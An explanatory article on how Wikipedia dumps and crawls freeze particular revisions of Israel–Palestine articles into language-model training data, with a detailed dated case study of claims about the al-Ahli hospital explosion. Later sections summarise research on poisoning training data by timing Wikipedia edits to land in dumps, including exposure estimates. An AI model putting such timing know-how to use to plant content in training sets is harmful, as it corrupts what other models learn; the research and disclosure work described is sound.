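# Which revision gets frozen: training snapshots of fast-changing Israel–Palestine articles on Wikipedia

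## How a Wikipedia article becomes training data

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia written by volunteers, and readers can change it at almost any moment. It has long been part of the very large text collections used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which acquire most of what they know from this training. Developers copy Wikipedia on a particular day, train a model on that copy, and release the model months later. The date of the copy hardly matters for an article on medieval pottery, but for an article on an ongoing war it may determine which death toll the model learns or whom it names as responsible for an explosion.

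Articles on the Israel–Palestine conflict are a hard case for training snapshots. Editing on the topic rose sharply after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and during the Gaza war that followed. When an explosion hit al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza ten days after the attack, editors wrote about it while the news reports they relied on were still changing. Volunteers can go on correcting a live article for years, but their corrections don't reach a copy already saved for training.

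### From a saved edit to an answer

Suppose an editor adds the sentence "The strike killed 40 people" to an article about a hypothetical strike and saves it at 2 p.m. Wikipedia's software stores the whole article as a new revision, with its own number and time, and keeps the earlier revisions in the article's public history. An hour later, a second editor who distrusts the source removes the sentence. This is a revert, which Wikipedia's edit warring policy defines as any edit that undoes another editor's work, in whole or in part, whether with a button or manually. If the two editors keep restoring and removing the sentence, they are in an edit war, and being right is not a defence under the policy.

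Suppose the sentence is back on the page by evening. Officials lower the toll to 25 overnight, and an editor changes the figure at nine the next morning. If someone copies the page between that evening and the edit, the copy will contain the old, higher toll.

The copy may be a dump, a bulk copy of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, offers for download. The kind that developers use for training holds one revision of each article, so a dump that copies the article that night contains the 40 and not the 25. Or the copy may come from a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a US nonprofit, has published crawls since about 2008. A crawler that reaches the article at midnight also saves the 40. It may save even older text, because many sites republish Wikipedia. One personal website has a copy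 of the article *Wikipedia and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, apparently from March 2026, that lacks a passage later added to the live page about a World Jewish Congress report from that month. A crawler that saves the website's copy today records the old text under a new date.

Developers clean raw dumps before training on them, because the dumps contain wikitext, a markup language full of brackets and templates (reusable blocks that insert boxes, notices and other content). *Wikipedia's political bias*, a research review by Clayoquot and Bayer in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes how two groups did this in 2025. The makers of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, downloaded the English-language dumps of March 2025 and converted the wikitext to plain text with a program called wtf_wikipedia. The French startup PleIAs, for its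 Common Corpus, instead used dumps of the finished web pages to keep all the text that readers see. The choice can matter for a disputed article, because the box at the top that warns of the dispute is a template, and a conversion to plain text may drop it but keep the disputed sentence. The Common Pile does include talk pages, where editors argue about wording, so it retains some of the dispute as well as the resulting text.

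Next comes pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from the cleaned text. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. After every batch of guesses, it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. In this example, training makes "40" more probable after "The strike killed". The Common Pile group trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Someone who later asks such a model how many people the strike killed may get "40" from the parameters alone. Many current chatbots can also search the web and might find the corrected figure, 25. Without a search, the model will not give that figure unless it reached the training text by some other path.

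Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text. Take the probability that the model gave to each token, multiply these probabilities together, and for a text of N tokens take the Nth root and invert it:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model splits "The strike killed 40 people" into five tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the sentence's perplexity is 2. If 25 replaces 40 and the model gives that number a probability of 1/64, with the other tokens still at 1/2, the perplexity rises to 4. The version with 40 has the lower perplexity, so it is more familiar to the model.

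Developers usually publish a stated cutoff date for a model's training data, but it is a poor guide to how recent the text from any single source is. The Common Pile came out in June 2025 with Wikipedia text from March. A developer who added June news stories to it could truthfully state a cutoff of June 2025, even though the model's Wikipedia text would lack every edit from April and May. A model's effective cutoff for a source, the date that fits its knowledge of that source, can therefore be well before the stated cutoff.

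### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

Estimates of Wikipedia's share of training data differ widely. In 2023 Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote that Wikipedia is almost always the largest source in the training data of language models. Clayoquot and Bayer checked the study she cited and found that Wikipedia made up 0.19% of the tokens, second to a corpus of patents.

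The Common Pile allows a closer look because its makers published their recipe. After filtering, the Wikimedia wikis (Wikipedia and seven sister projects) made up 57.4 of 1,838.3 gigabytes, about 3.1%. The makers then repeated sources that had produced good small models and used less of those that had produced poor ones. Wikimedia text and 18 other sources got the highest weight, six repetitions, so the sentence about the 40 dead would appear six times in a mix like this. The weighting raised the Wikimedia share to 8.6% of the training mix, the fifth largest.

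These shares are probably higher than in most commercial training sets, because the Common Pile leaves out the ordinary copyrighted web pages that would lower them. The companies behind the leading models do not publish comparable figures. Even a small overall share can have a substantial influence on a particular answer. For an event that few outlets covered, a Wikipedia article and its republished copies may be a good part of the training text about it.

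### Who may edit, and how fast

Whether a copy contains the 40 or the 25 depends on how long each figure stays on the live page. Special rules for pages about the Arab–Israeli conflict affect how long that is. The notice announcing these rules, Wikipedia's *Arab Israeli Arbitration Enforcement* template, was on about 5,400 pages in mid-2025.

To edit content about the conflict, a volunteer needs an account that is at least 30 days old and has at least 500 edits. Everyone else can only request a change and wait for a qualified editor to act on it. Enforcement can be strict, and Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, mentions a clerk who held that a newcomer breaks the rule just by starting a draft on the topic. The requirement keeps out most passing vandals, so crude bad edits are rarer. It also slows corrections, because a witness who registers to fix a wrong figure must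 either qualify first or wait for a qualified editor to make the change.

Wikipedia editors may make no more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, but on pages about the Israel–Palestine conflict the limit is one. Under the general rule, two editors who used all their reverts could change a sentence back and forth six times a day, and each wording would stand for four hours on average. Under the one-revert rule they could change it twice, and the average would be twelve hours. Administrators can block people for edit warring well before they reach either limit. The limit applies to each editor, so a dispute among ten editors can still move quickly. Adding a sentence is not ordinarily a revert, so an article on a breaking event can grow by the minute. Removing obvious vandalism does not count towards the limit.

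Full protection, the strictest level, allows only administrators (volunteers with extra powers) to edit a page. The article "Gaza genocide" was locked this way in autumn 2025, and Israel National News reported that the lock would last until 4 November or until editors had settled their disputes. The notice on the page included a disclaimer that protection "is not an endorsement of the current version". Unless an administrator edits the article, every copy made during a lock contains the same text, whatever its merits.

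The Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers above the administrators, rules on editors' conduct but not on the content of articles. It has had rules for editing about the conflict since 2008. In January 2025 it closed the case Palestine-Israel articles 5 and barred eight editors from the topic, six from the pro-Palestinian side and two from the pro-Israeli side. It also created the balanced editing restriction, under which an editor may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days on the conflict. The Jerusalem Post reported that administrators can impose it on editors who concentrate heavily on the topic, even if they have broken no conduct rule. In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors over their conduct outside Wikipedia, according to the Jewish Journal.

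The committee has continued to remove prolific editors in 2026. *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says*, from JNS, a news agency with a pro-Israel outlook, reports that the committee voted 7–5 in January to ban the account Iskandar323 from the whole site and 12–0 on 28 April to ban M.Bitton. Together, the two accounts had made more than 110,000 edits. The latest decision came in late November, when the committee imposed a topic ban on an editor with more than 18,700 edits, as JNS reported in *Wikipedia indefinitely bans anti-Israel user from editing pages about Palestinian conflict*. The rules may also expand to cover more topics. A March 2026 statement on Wikipedia's arbitration requests page, *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, would extend them to the Iran–Israel proxy conflict, including the 2026 Iran war.

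Bans and editing quotas remove some of the most active editors from the revert cycle, which probably slows it, but they don't change the text those editors have already written.

### Three ways a copy can mislead

A copy can include a bad edit that was live only briefly, though the odds are low for any one article. If a false sentence stands for ten minutes in a 30-day month, a copy taken at a random moment that month has a 1 in 4,320 chance of including it. But if each of 5,400 pages had one such edit a month, a monthly copy of them all would include one or two on average. The account requirement should keep the actual rate of bad edits below the one assumed here, at least on articles where administrators enforce it from the start.

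A copy can also predate a correction. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, criticised the "Gaza genocide" article on its talk page in early November 2025, and several outlets wrongly reported that he had locked it. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) now carries a correction dated 4 November, and Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* has one too. But a forum post, *Save the receipt, next time these bums ask for your donation*, had already reproduced Al Jazeera's first version, which says Wales blocked the page. A crawl of the forum would pick up that claim without the correction. A copied Wikipedia article becomes outdated in the same way when one of its sources later changes its account. In such cases a later revision is clearly the better one to use, because it has the better figure or the right name.

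A copy can also freeze one side's wording of a dispute that is still open. During the lock, the article's opening, as quoted by Gizmodo, defined the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel, and cited a UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars among those who recognise it. Wales called the claim highly contested and proposed an opening reporting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have variously applied and rejected the term. The Israeli government rejects it; the former prime minister Ehud Olmert has spoken of war crimes but stopped short of calling them genocide. A copy from those days puts the locked wording into a model's training data, and a copy from a month when the wording differed would put in that version instead. A later revision can correct a death toll, but it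 does not resolve this problem in the same way, because its wording may be just as disputed.

Such wording can also last for years, so successive copies of Wikipedia include it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that monitors antisemitism, counted 382 edits by Iskandar323 across six articles and found 346 of them still in place after the ban. Stub's *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site* (October 2026) reported the count and the ADL's complaint that these pages feed AI training. The count is evidence that the text survived, but calling it biased is the ADL's judgement. Wikipedia's editors have treated the ADL as a generally unreliable source on the conflict since 2024, a decision the ADL disputes. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) in turn accuses the ADL and its allies of pressing the Wikimedia Foundation in order to shape what people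 get from search and AI. Tech for Palestine also has a stake in the dispute, as Jewish Insider reported in 2024 that editors from its ranks had coordinated changes to articles on the conflict. Both organisations say that Wikipedia's wording reaches AI systems.

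## Dating the claims: the al-Ahli hospital explosion

To tell whether a saved revision is out of date, a researcher needs a record from outside Wikipedia of who claimed what and when. That record is long for the explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital because the first headlines, the death toll and the findings on the cause all changed, some more than once.

The explosion happened at 6:59 p.m. in Gaza on 17 October 2023, which is 15:59 in UTC, the time standard Wikipedia uses to date its revisions. New Statesman (2023) gives the time as 4.59pm GMT, but London was on summer time that day, an hour ahead of GMT. A one-hour error matters when headlines change within two or three hours. All times below are in UTC.

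### The first headlines

Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs the newspaper's coverage from its live blog and copies of its homepage in the Internet Archive. The blog first mentioned the explosion at 17:36, reporting an Israeli strike and at least 200 dead and citing Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry. Three minutes later it added that the Israeli military was looking into the reports.

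By 18:09 the headline across the homepage was "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say", and by 18:25 a second line gave the death toll as 500 or more. Israel's call for caution appeared by 19:44. By 20:01 the main headline no longer included "Israeli" but kept "Strike", and the line below it gave Israel's explanation that a Palestinian rocket had misfired. By 20:28 "Blast" had replaced "Strike", and "Hundreds" had replaced the figure of 500.

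The archive saves that homepage about once every seven minutes, so it can miss a short-lived headline. Poynter (2023) quotes one that is not among Nieman Lab's copies: "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says".

Other outlets differed in the details. At 17:51 the BBC posted that hundreds were "feared dead or injured" in an Israeli air strike (quoted in NewsGuard, 2023). Reuters first reported more than 300 killed, citing a civil defence official. According to PolitiFact, the Reuters headline was also the basis for a widely shared post by Hananya Naftali, an aide to Israel's prime minister, who wrote that the Israeli air force had struck a Hamas base inside the hospital. Naftali deleted the post and said he had relied on Reuters. If so, the apparent Israeli admission only repeated a news report.

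Most of these reports named the Palestinian officials behind the claim, so the corrections that followed were mainly about emphasis. On 23 October, the New York Times's editors wrote in a note that early versions "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and did not make clear that nobody could yet verify them. The note took no position on what had caused the explosion. Michigan Public's *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast* recounts that the BBC correspondent Jon Donnison had told viewers it was hard to see what else this could be but an Israeli airstrike. The BBC apologised for the speculation on 23 October, but maintained that Donnison had never reported an Israeli strike as fact. On 25 October, Le Monde told its readers that it had not been cautious enough and promised to make Hamas's control of the ministry clear in future.

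### From 500 dead to 471

The New York Times' *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) gives the usual account, that Hamas put the toll at 500 and then lowered it to 471. The journalist David Zweig doubts that Gaza's health ministry ever announced 500 deaths. In Silent Lunch's *Did the Entire Media Industry Misquote a Hamas Spokesperson?*, Zweig says he asked a dozen reporters and press offices where the number came from, and none supplied a source.

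The closest Zweig found to an original source was an interview with the ministry's spokesman, Ashraf al-Qidra, which Al Jazeera's Arabic account posted at 17:50. Zweig hired two translators. One translated the key word as "victims" and the other as "casualties", both of which can include the injured. The second translator ruled out "deaths". Al Jazeera's English account had posted "At least 500 Palestinians killed" 11 minutes before the Arabic post, and Zweig suspects that the other outlets copied the claim from there.

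The mistranslation is plausible but unproven. Two early reports fit it. The BBC wrote "dead or injured", and the web address of Reuters' *In deadly day for Gaza, hospital strike kills hundreds*, published that day, still contains the phrase "500 victims". But Zweig concedes that al-Qidra may have given another interview. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, still lists 500 as the ministry's first death toll and says al-Qidra at first put the injured at 600. If both numbers date from the same evening, 500 can hardly have been the dead and injured combined.

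On either account, "500 killed" is out of date, because the ministry's own figure has been 471 since 18 October. But if Zweig is right, the ministry did not lower its toll, and 471 was its first count of the dead.

That count has problems of its own. The ministry also reported 342 injured, which makes nearly 1.4 deaths for every injury. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the ratio unusually high, found the toll out of proportion to the visible damage and could not corroborate it. Other estimates are lower:

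- Mohammed Abu Selmia, the director of al-Shifa Hospital, which received the victims, put the dead at about 250.
- The figure of about 200, usually credited to the Anglican diocese that runs al-Ahli, came from the board chair of an American organisation that supports the diocese.
- US intelligence estimated 100 to 300, and probably the low end of that range, according to NDTV's *Human Rights Body Says Rocket Misfire Likely Cause Of Gaza Hospital Blast*.
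- A European official spoke of 10 to 50, as The Dispatch's *A Dark Day for the Middle East—and Journalism* reported.

Unlike these, Airwars's count comes with a published method that an outsider could repeat. Its researchers collected relatives' posts and press interviews and matched names to a list of the dead that the ministry released on 26 October. They identified at least 63 civilians killed, as many as 27 of them children. Airwars treats this as a minimum and the ministry's 471 as the upper limit. If the identifications are right, the European official's estimate was too low.

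*Israeli Disinformation*, a 2024 analysis by Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, confuses dead and injured in the opposite direction. It lists the American estimate of 100 to 300 deaths as "casualties", a term that can include the injured.

### What hit the courtyard

Hamas immediately blamed an Israeli airstrike. The Israeli military blamed a failed rocket launch by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, and Islamic Jihad denied it. The military's statement of 18 October, *Failed Rocket Launch by Islamic Jihad Hits Al Ahli Hospital* (IDF, 2023), came with aerial video and a recording that Israel says is of two Hamas operatives discussing the misfire. An official Israeli account had also posted footage of rocket launches, then removed it when users noticed that the time stamp was an hour after the explosion, according to JURIST's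 *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023). On 18 October the US government concluded that Israel was not responsible, citing overhead imagery, intercepts and public material.

Independent investigators could not reach the site, so they worked from video, sound and photographs. On 20 October Britain's Channel 4 News and Earshot, a group that analyses audio evidence, published a study of the projectile's sound. They used the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a moving object approaches or recedes, and concluded that the projectile had come from the east, whereas Israel said it came from the west. Forensic Architecture reached a similar conclusion the same day from footage of the blast site. An acoustics expert who examined the sound for CNN found evidence of movement but not of its direction.

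On 21 October the Associated Press (AP), CNN and the Wall Street Journal each pointed to a rocket from Gaza as the likely cause. AP's *Rocket from Gaza appeared to go astray, likely caused deadly hospital explosion* (2023) drew on more than a dozen videos, satellite images and photographs, and half a dozen experts agreed that a stray rocket was the most likely explanation. CNN reviewed dozens of videos and warned that without access to the site "no conclusion can be definitive". The Journal relied on four videos.

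All three emphasized one clip from an Al Jazeera live broadcast. In it, a light climbs over Gaza City, changes course and bursts, and seconds later there is an explosion on the hospital grounds. The clip appeared to show a rocket failing and falling on the hospital.

On 24 October The New York Times published its analysis of the clip. Its reporters synchronised the footage with five other videos, shot from different sides, and traced the missile back to a launch point near the Israeli town of Nahal Oz. It had burst at least two miles from the hospital and most likely had nothing to do with the explosion. The reporters still considered a failed Palestinian rocket plausible but did not determine the cause.

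Forensic Architecture later worked out the same object's path in three dimensions and placed the burst 5 km up and 5.7 km from the hospital. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from that height would take about 32 seconds to land (the group gives 31). The explosion at the hospital came 8 seconds after the burst.

Without the clip, the case for a rocket rests largely on the damage. Human Rights Watch measured the crater from photographs at about 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 centimetres deep. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, told CNN that even the smallest American guided bomb Israel uses leaves a crater three metres wide. Patrick Senft, a weapons researcher, expected a 155-millimetre artillery shell that explodes on impact to leave a crater of about five metres. The large fireball and burnt-out cars also suggested burning rocket fuel.

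Human Rights Watch concluded in a 26 November report that an "apparent" rocket of a kind common among Palestinian armed groups had hit the grounds, and that a large air-dropped bomb was "highly unlikely". It had studied videos and satellite images, consulted experts and interviewed five witnesses, but did not determine who had launched the rocket. Palestinian organisations objected that Human Rights Watch had largely overlooked the possibility of a new Israeli munition, according to The New Arab's *Palestinian NGOs slam Human Rights Watch report on Gaza Baptist hospital blast*.

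Forensic Architecture challenged the fuel explanation in February 2024. It tracked the 17 rockets in the salvo that Israel had blamed and found that all of them stopped flaring about 4 km west of the hospital, after similar distances and at similar speeds. An unnamed aerospace expert took this to mean that all 17 had used up their propellant, leaving none to fuel a fireball. The finding covers only the rockets visible in the footage. Human Rights Watch, which looked at a barrage from the same direction, had concluded that nobody could track the rockets precisely once their lights went out. Forensic Architecture calls what happened at al-Ahli "inconclusive".

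Medical testimony conflicts too. Ghassan Abu-Sittah, a surgeon working in the hospital that evening, told Forensic Architecture for a report in October 2024 that fragments had caused most of the injuries. A nurse at al-Shifa had told Human Rights Watch that most of the wounded had serious burns.

Remnants of the munition might settle the matter, but none have been made public. A witness told Human Rights Watch that employees of Gaza's interior ministry had collected all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world, and another, Ghazi Hamad, later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". In an assessment last updated on 23 October 2025, Airwars still classed the incident as contested, but noted that most investigations had found that a Palestinian rocket was the likely cause.

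### Corrections that needed correcting

It is tempting to treat the newest version of each report as the true one. The al-Ahli coverage shows why that is unsafe.

PBS, the US public broadcaster, carried AP's first-day story, *Israel and Hamas trade blame after Gaza City hospital explosion* (Jobain, Kullab and colleagues, 2023). On 23 October PBS removed the death toll from the headline and added a note that US and Israeli officials had "conclusively determined" that a militant rocket was to blame. A day later a senior US intelligence official told the New York Times that the agencies had high confidence in that view but could not rule out that new information would change it. A Wikipedia editor who copied the PBS note would have made the article more current but less accurate on this point. The body of the PBS story still gives the ministry's death toll of 500, and its web address still contains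 the old headline.

CNN revised its investigation, *Forensic analysis of images and videos suggests rocket caused Gaza hospital blast*, in early November. In the corrected text, Murphy, Polglase and colleagues write that the object in the Al Jazeera clip probably came from Israel and was unlikely to be connected with the hospital. But they still conclude near the top that a rocket from Gaza "broke up midair", which is what the clip had seemed to show.

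AP also dropped the clip that month but kept its conclusion. In *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, Biesecker cites other videos of rocket launches, the militants' own posts about firing, and the modest damage. One of the videos, from the Israeli border community of Netiv Ha'asara, shows a salvo followed by a large explosion. Le Monde had concluded in October that this explosion happened in another place, more than 20 seconds before the one at the hospital. Biesecker puts the launch of the missile in the clip near Alumim, whereas the New York Times had traced it to Nahal Oz. AP's update is the better source on the clip, but part of its remaining evidence is in doubt.

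Other outlets introduced some errors when they retold a correction. The New York Times had found that a missile from Nahal Oz never came near the hospital, but Middle East Eye's *Gaza hospital strike* reported that, according to the Times, the projectile that hit the hospital had come from Nahal Oz. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, ran a similar headline.

Even a republished copy can differ from its original. The Las Vegas Review-Journal ran AP's update under the title *AP releases new analysis of video*, with "terrorists" where AP had written "militants", even inside a quotation from the US intelligence director's office. Articles can also change after publication. News Sniffer, a site that logs changes to news articles, recorded 14 changes to the New York Times analysis and 20 to BBC's *Gaza hospital*, an article on the same evidence. Any dated list of claims should therefore cite the original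 publisher and record which version it used.

### Sorting the claims

The table sorts the main claims into three groups. A claim is superseded if its source, or the outlets that carried it, later corrected or withdrew it. It is contested if informed parties still dispute it, and settled if they no longer do. Each date is when the claim appeared, in 2023 unless another year is given.

| Date | Claim | Made by | Status | Why |
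|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | The explosion happened in the hospital grounds at about 6:59 p.m. local time | Several videos | Settled | Both sides' accounts fit it |
| 17 October | At least 500 people died | Health ministry, as news outlets reported it | Superseded | The ministry's figure is now 471 |
| 17 October | An Israeli airstrike was the cause | Health ministry, Hamas | Contested | Hamas maintains it; Israel and most investigators reject it |
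| 17 October | A failed Islamic Jihad rocket was the cause | Israeli military, later the US | Contested | Islamic Jihad denies it and no remnants are public |
| 18 October | 471 people died | Health ministry | Contested | Israel disputes it; nobody has verified it |
| October | About 250, about 200, or 100 to 300 people died | Al-Shifa's director, the diocese's supporters, US intelligence | Contested | They conflict with the ministry's figure |
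| 21 October | The Al Jazeera clip shows the rocket that hit the hospital | AP, CNN | Superseded | Both withdrew it in November |
| 23 October | US officials have "conclusively" determined the cause | PBS | Superseded | A US official gave a weaker account the next day |
| 24 October | The missile in the clip came from Israel | The New York Times | Contested | Israel denies firing interceptors there at the time |
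| 26 November | A large air-dropped bomb is highly unlikely | Human Rights Watch | Contested | Hamas still blames an Israeli bomb |
| February 2024 | All 17 rockets had used up their fuel | Forensic Architecture | Contested | The rocket explanation preferred by others needs unburnt fuel |
| By October 2025 | At least 63 civilians died | Airwars | Settled, as a minimum | The ministry's, al-Shifa's and the US figures are all higher |

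The claim that an Israeli airstrike caused the explosion was the hardest to classify. When many outlets rewrote their headlines, they withdrew their own emphasis on an unverified claim, but the party that made the claim still stands by it, so it is contested rather than superseded. A sentence such as "An Israeli strike killed 500 people" therefore has to be split, with the toll classed as superseded and the cause as contested.

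Although the origin of the missile in the clip is contested, AP, CNN, the Washington Post, Le Monde, Human Rights Watch and Forensic Architecture all agree with the New York Times that it was Israeli or came from Israel. The Israeli military denies this, and a few others also disagree, including the defence analyst Justin Bronk, who saw a rocket motor breaking up, as quoted in The Washington Post's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023). The evidence that a Palestinian rocket caused the hospital explosion is weaker than the evidence that the missile in the clip was Israeli, though most investigators lean towards the rocket explanation.

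Whether a claim is settled can also depend on attribution. It is settled that the ministry reported 471 deaths, but not that 471 people died. A revision that attributes the number to the ministry can therefore stay accurate even if someone later disproves the number.

Each entry must also be about the right event. An artillery flare shell had already damaged al-Ahli on 14 October 2023. In April 2025, the BBC's *Gaza hospital hit by Israeli strike, Hamas says* reported an attack that, according to Hamas, destroyed the hospital's intensive care and surgery departments. A text that mentions an Israeli strike on al-Ahli may refer to the 2025 attack and contain no outdated claim.

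## Working out which revision a Wikipedia dump holds

Researchers can use a dated list of claims to judge a training set only if they know which revision the set contains. A raw dump includes the number of every revision in it. But many developers train on cleaned versions of dumps, some of which omit these numbers. Researchers then have to work out the revision from the dump's schedule and the article's public history.

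### How the dumps worked in 2023

In 2023 a new dump of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The date in a dump's name is the day the run began, but the dump software reached many articles hours later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied the timing by comparing the edits included in the dump of 1 June 2022 with those that missed it. The software sorted all articles by page number and divided them among several parallel jobs, each of which went through its share in order. The whole run took nearly a day.

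An edit could therefore miss a dump that included a later edit to another article. Suppose an editor lowers an explosion's death toll at noon in both the article on the explosion and the article on the war. If one job reached the explosion article at 9 a.m. and another reaches the war article at 3 p.m., the dump will have the old toll in the explosion article and the new toll in the war article. Readers of the live site could have seen that contradiction for a minute at most, but a model trained on the dump gets both figures.

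Older articles have lower page numbers, so a new article about a breaking event usually has one of the highest. The job that handled the last share of pages probably reached it late in the run.

Each run had two passes. According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, the first pass wrote "stub" files, which listed the pages and revisions with their numbers, times and sizes but no text. The second pass added the text of every listed revision, which took much longer. On a small test site, the first pass of one dump ended at 9:24 a.m. on 1 May 2024, and the article text was complete at 1:55 the next morning, according to Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024).

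The first pass determines which revision of an article goes into the dump. A correction made after that pass has listed the article stays out, even if the software writes the article's text hours later. MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has an option that lets the second pass copy text from an earlier dump to reduce the load on the database. The copied text still matches the listed revision, because any change of wording creates a new revision with a new number.

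The first regular dump after the al-Ahli explosion began on 20 October 2023, more than two days later. By then The New York Times had rewritten its headline and the health ministry had published its figure of 471 dead. Wording from the first evening could enter that dump only if no editor had replaced it. The next dump began on 1 November, after The New York Times had published its analysis of the Al Jazeera clip but before AP and CNN stopped relying on the clip.

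### Reading the revision number and time

A researcher with access to the dump can look up the revision directly. The file names show what each file contains. "Articles" files leave out talk pages and "meta" files include them. "Current" means one revision of each page, and "history" means every revision. The difference in size explains why developers usually train on a single revision. In May 2016 the current text of all English pages took up 128 gigabytes uncompressed and the full history 14.4 terabytes, more than a hundred times as much. The stub files are enough to find a revision number.

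Wikimedia splits the larger files by page number. In the 1 October 2020 dump, for example, the first piece of the articles file held pages 1 to 41,242, according to the documentation of corpus-wrangler, a library for processing the dumps. A researcher who knows an article's page number can download only the piece that contains that article.

Inside the file, each page has an entry in XML, a format that labels every item of data. Debian Wiki's *Main Page* (2026) has such an entry, from another site that runs on MediaWiki:

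| Label | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, under `page` | 1 | The page number |
| `id`, under `revision` | 1344 | The revision number |
| `parentid` | 1177 | The number of the revision before it |
| `timestamp` | 2026-02-19T19:00:35Z | When the editor saved the revision, in UTC |
| `sha1` | 3azkz31i… | A fingerprint of the text |

The entry uses the label `id` for the page, the revision and the editor's account, so a script that takes the first `id` it finds will return the page number instead of the revision number. The fingerprint is useful in an edit war because a revert that restores an earlier text exactly has a new revision number but the same fingerprint as the earlier revision.

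The timestamp gives the time of the edit, not the time of the copy. The first pass must have listed the article between that edit and the next one in its history. That interval is a few minutes if editors were changing the article every few minutes, but it may be months if the article was rarely edited.

Wikimedia keeps old dumps on its servers for only about six months, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* (2017), a set that researchers archived for this reason. The Internet Archive has many older dumps. A later full-history dump can also serve, because it includes the earlier revisions with their times. Community Data Science (2026) offers a program, wikiq, that turns such a dump into a table with one row per revision. If editors have renamed an article, even the rows from before the change carry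 its latest title. Articles on breaking events often change names, so searching by page number is safer.

### How long bad edits survive

Carlini and colleagues also measured how quickly editors undo one another's work. They collected all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by common phrases in the edit comments. About half of the reverts came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but about 32% took more than an hour. The true times are probably longer, because the researchers assumed that each revert undid only the edit just before it.

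From these figures the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into the dump for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. The estimates would be lower if they accounted for blocks and limits on rapid editing, and higher if they allowed for repeated attempts on each article. The researchers made no edits, and they disclosed the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

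These averages cover all of Wikipedia. The account requirement probably makes crude edits rarer on articles about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but an outdated claim is seldom a crude edit. An editor usually adds it in good faith, with a source, and it stays until somebody notices that the source has changed. The times that Carlini and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how long an outdated death toll stays in an article.

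### The odds of freezing a given wording

If two wordings alternate, the chance that a dump freezes one of them is its share of the time:

P(A) = time with A ÷ (time with A + time with B)

If wording A is live for 16 hours a day and wording B for 8, a dump has a two-in-three chance of holding A. The number of reverts doesn't affect this chance. Whether editors swap two wordings every four hours or every twelve, each wording is live for half the time. So the one-revert rule slows an edit war but doesn't by itself favour either wording.

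A superseded claim more often stands once and then disappears for good. If it stands for h days and there are D days between dumps, the chance that a dump catches it is about

P ≈ h ÷ D

as long as h is smaller than D. On average D was 15.2 days when there were two dumps a month, and it is 30.4 days with one.

| Standing time | Two dumps a month | One dump a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 0.1% |
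| 2.5 hours | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 days | 10% | 5% |
| 7 days | 46% | 23% |

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. With two dumps a month, a bad edit made at a random moment would then have about a 0.7% chance of ending up in a dump, roughly a tenth of their estimate for a deliberate attempt to get one in.

The formula gives the chance that *some* dump contains the wording. A developer usually trains on only one, and the chance that a particular dump contains the wording is smaller. If a wording stood for 1.5 days, a dump picked at random from that year has a 1.5 in 365 chance, or 0.4%, of containing it. A model is much more likely to learn an outdated claim that stood for weeks than one that lasted an evening, however many people saw it that evening.

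The calculation also assumes that the wording appeared at a random point between dumps. For a known event, it is better to check the dump dates. If one editor added a wording on the evening of 17 October 2023 and another replaced it 36 hours later, on the morning of the 19th, its chance of entering the dump of 20 October was zero, not 10%. If it had stayed for four days, the dump would certainly have included it. The uneven gaps between dumps on the 1st and the 20th have a similar effect, which averages out over many wordings but not for a single event.

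Dumps can also fail. Users reported broken files in the English dump of September 2025 on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), where Wikimedia's engineers track their work. When a dump is unusable, D is longer than you would expect from the schedule.

Edit wars make these assumptions even less reliable. If a wording is removed and restored several times, its periods on the page must be added together, so six periods of six hours count as 1.5 days. A wording's share of the whole day may also be the wrong measure, because if its opponents are mostly asleep when the job reaches the article, it is more likely to be copied than that share suggests. A lock keeps one wording in place, and with monthly dumps a seven-day lock has about a 23% chance of including the moment of the copy. An editor may also time a change to get it into the dump, in which case the timing is not random.

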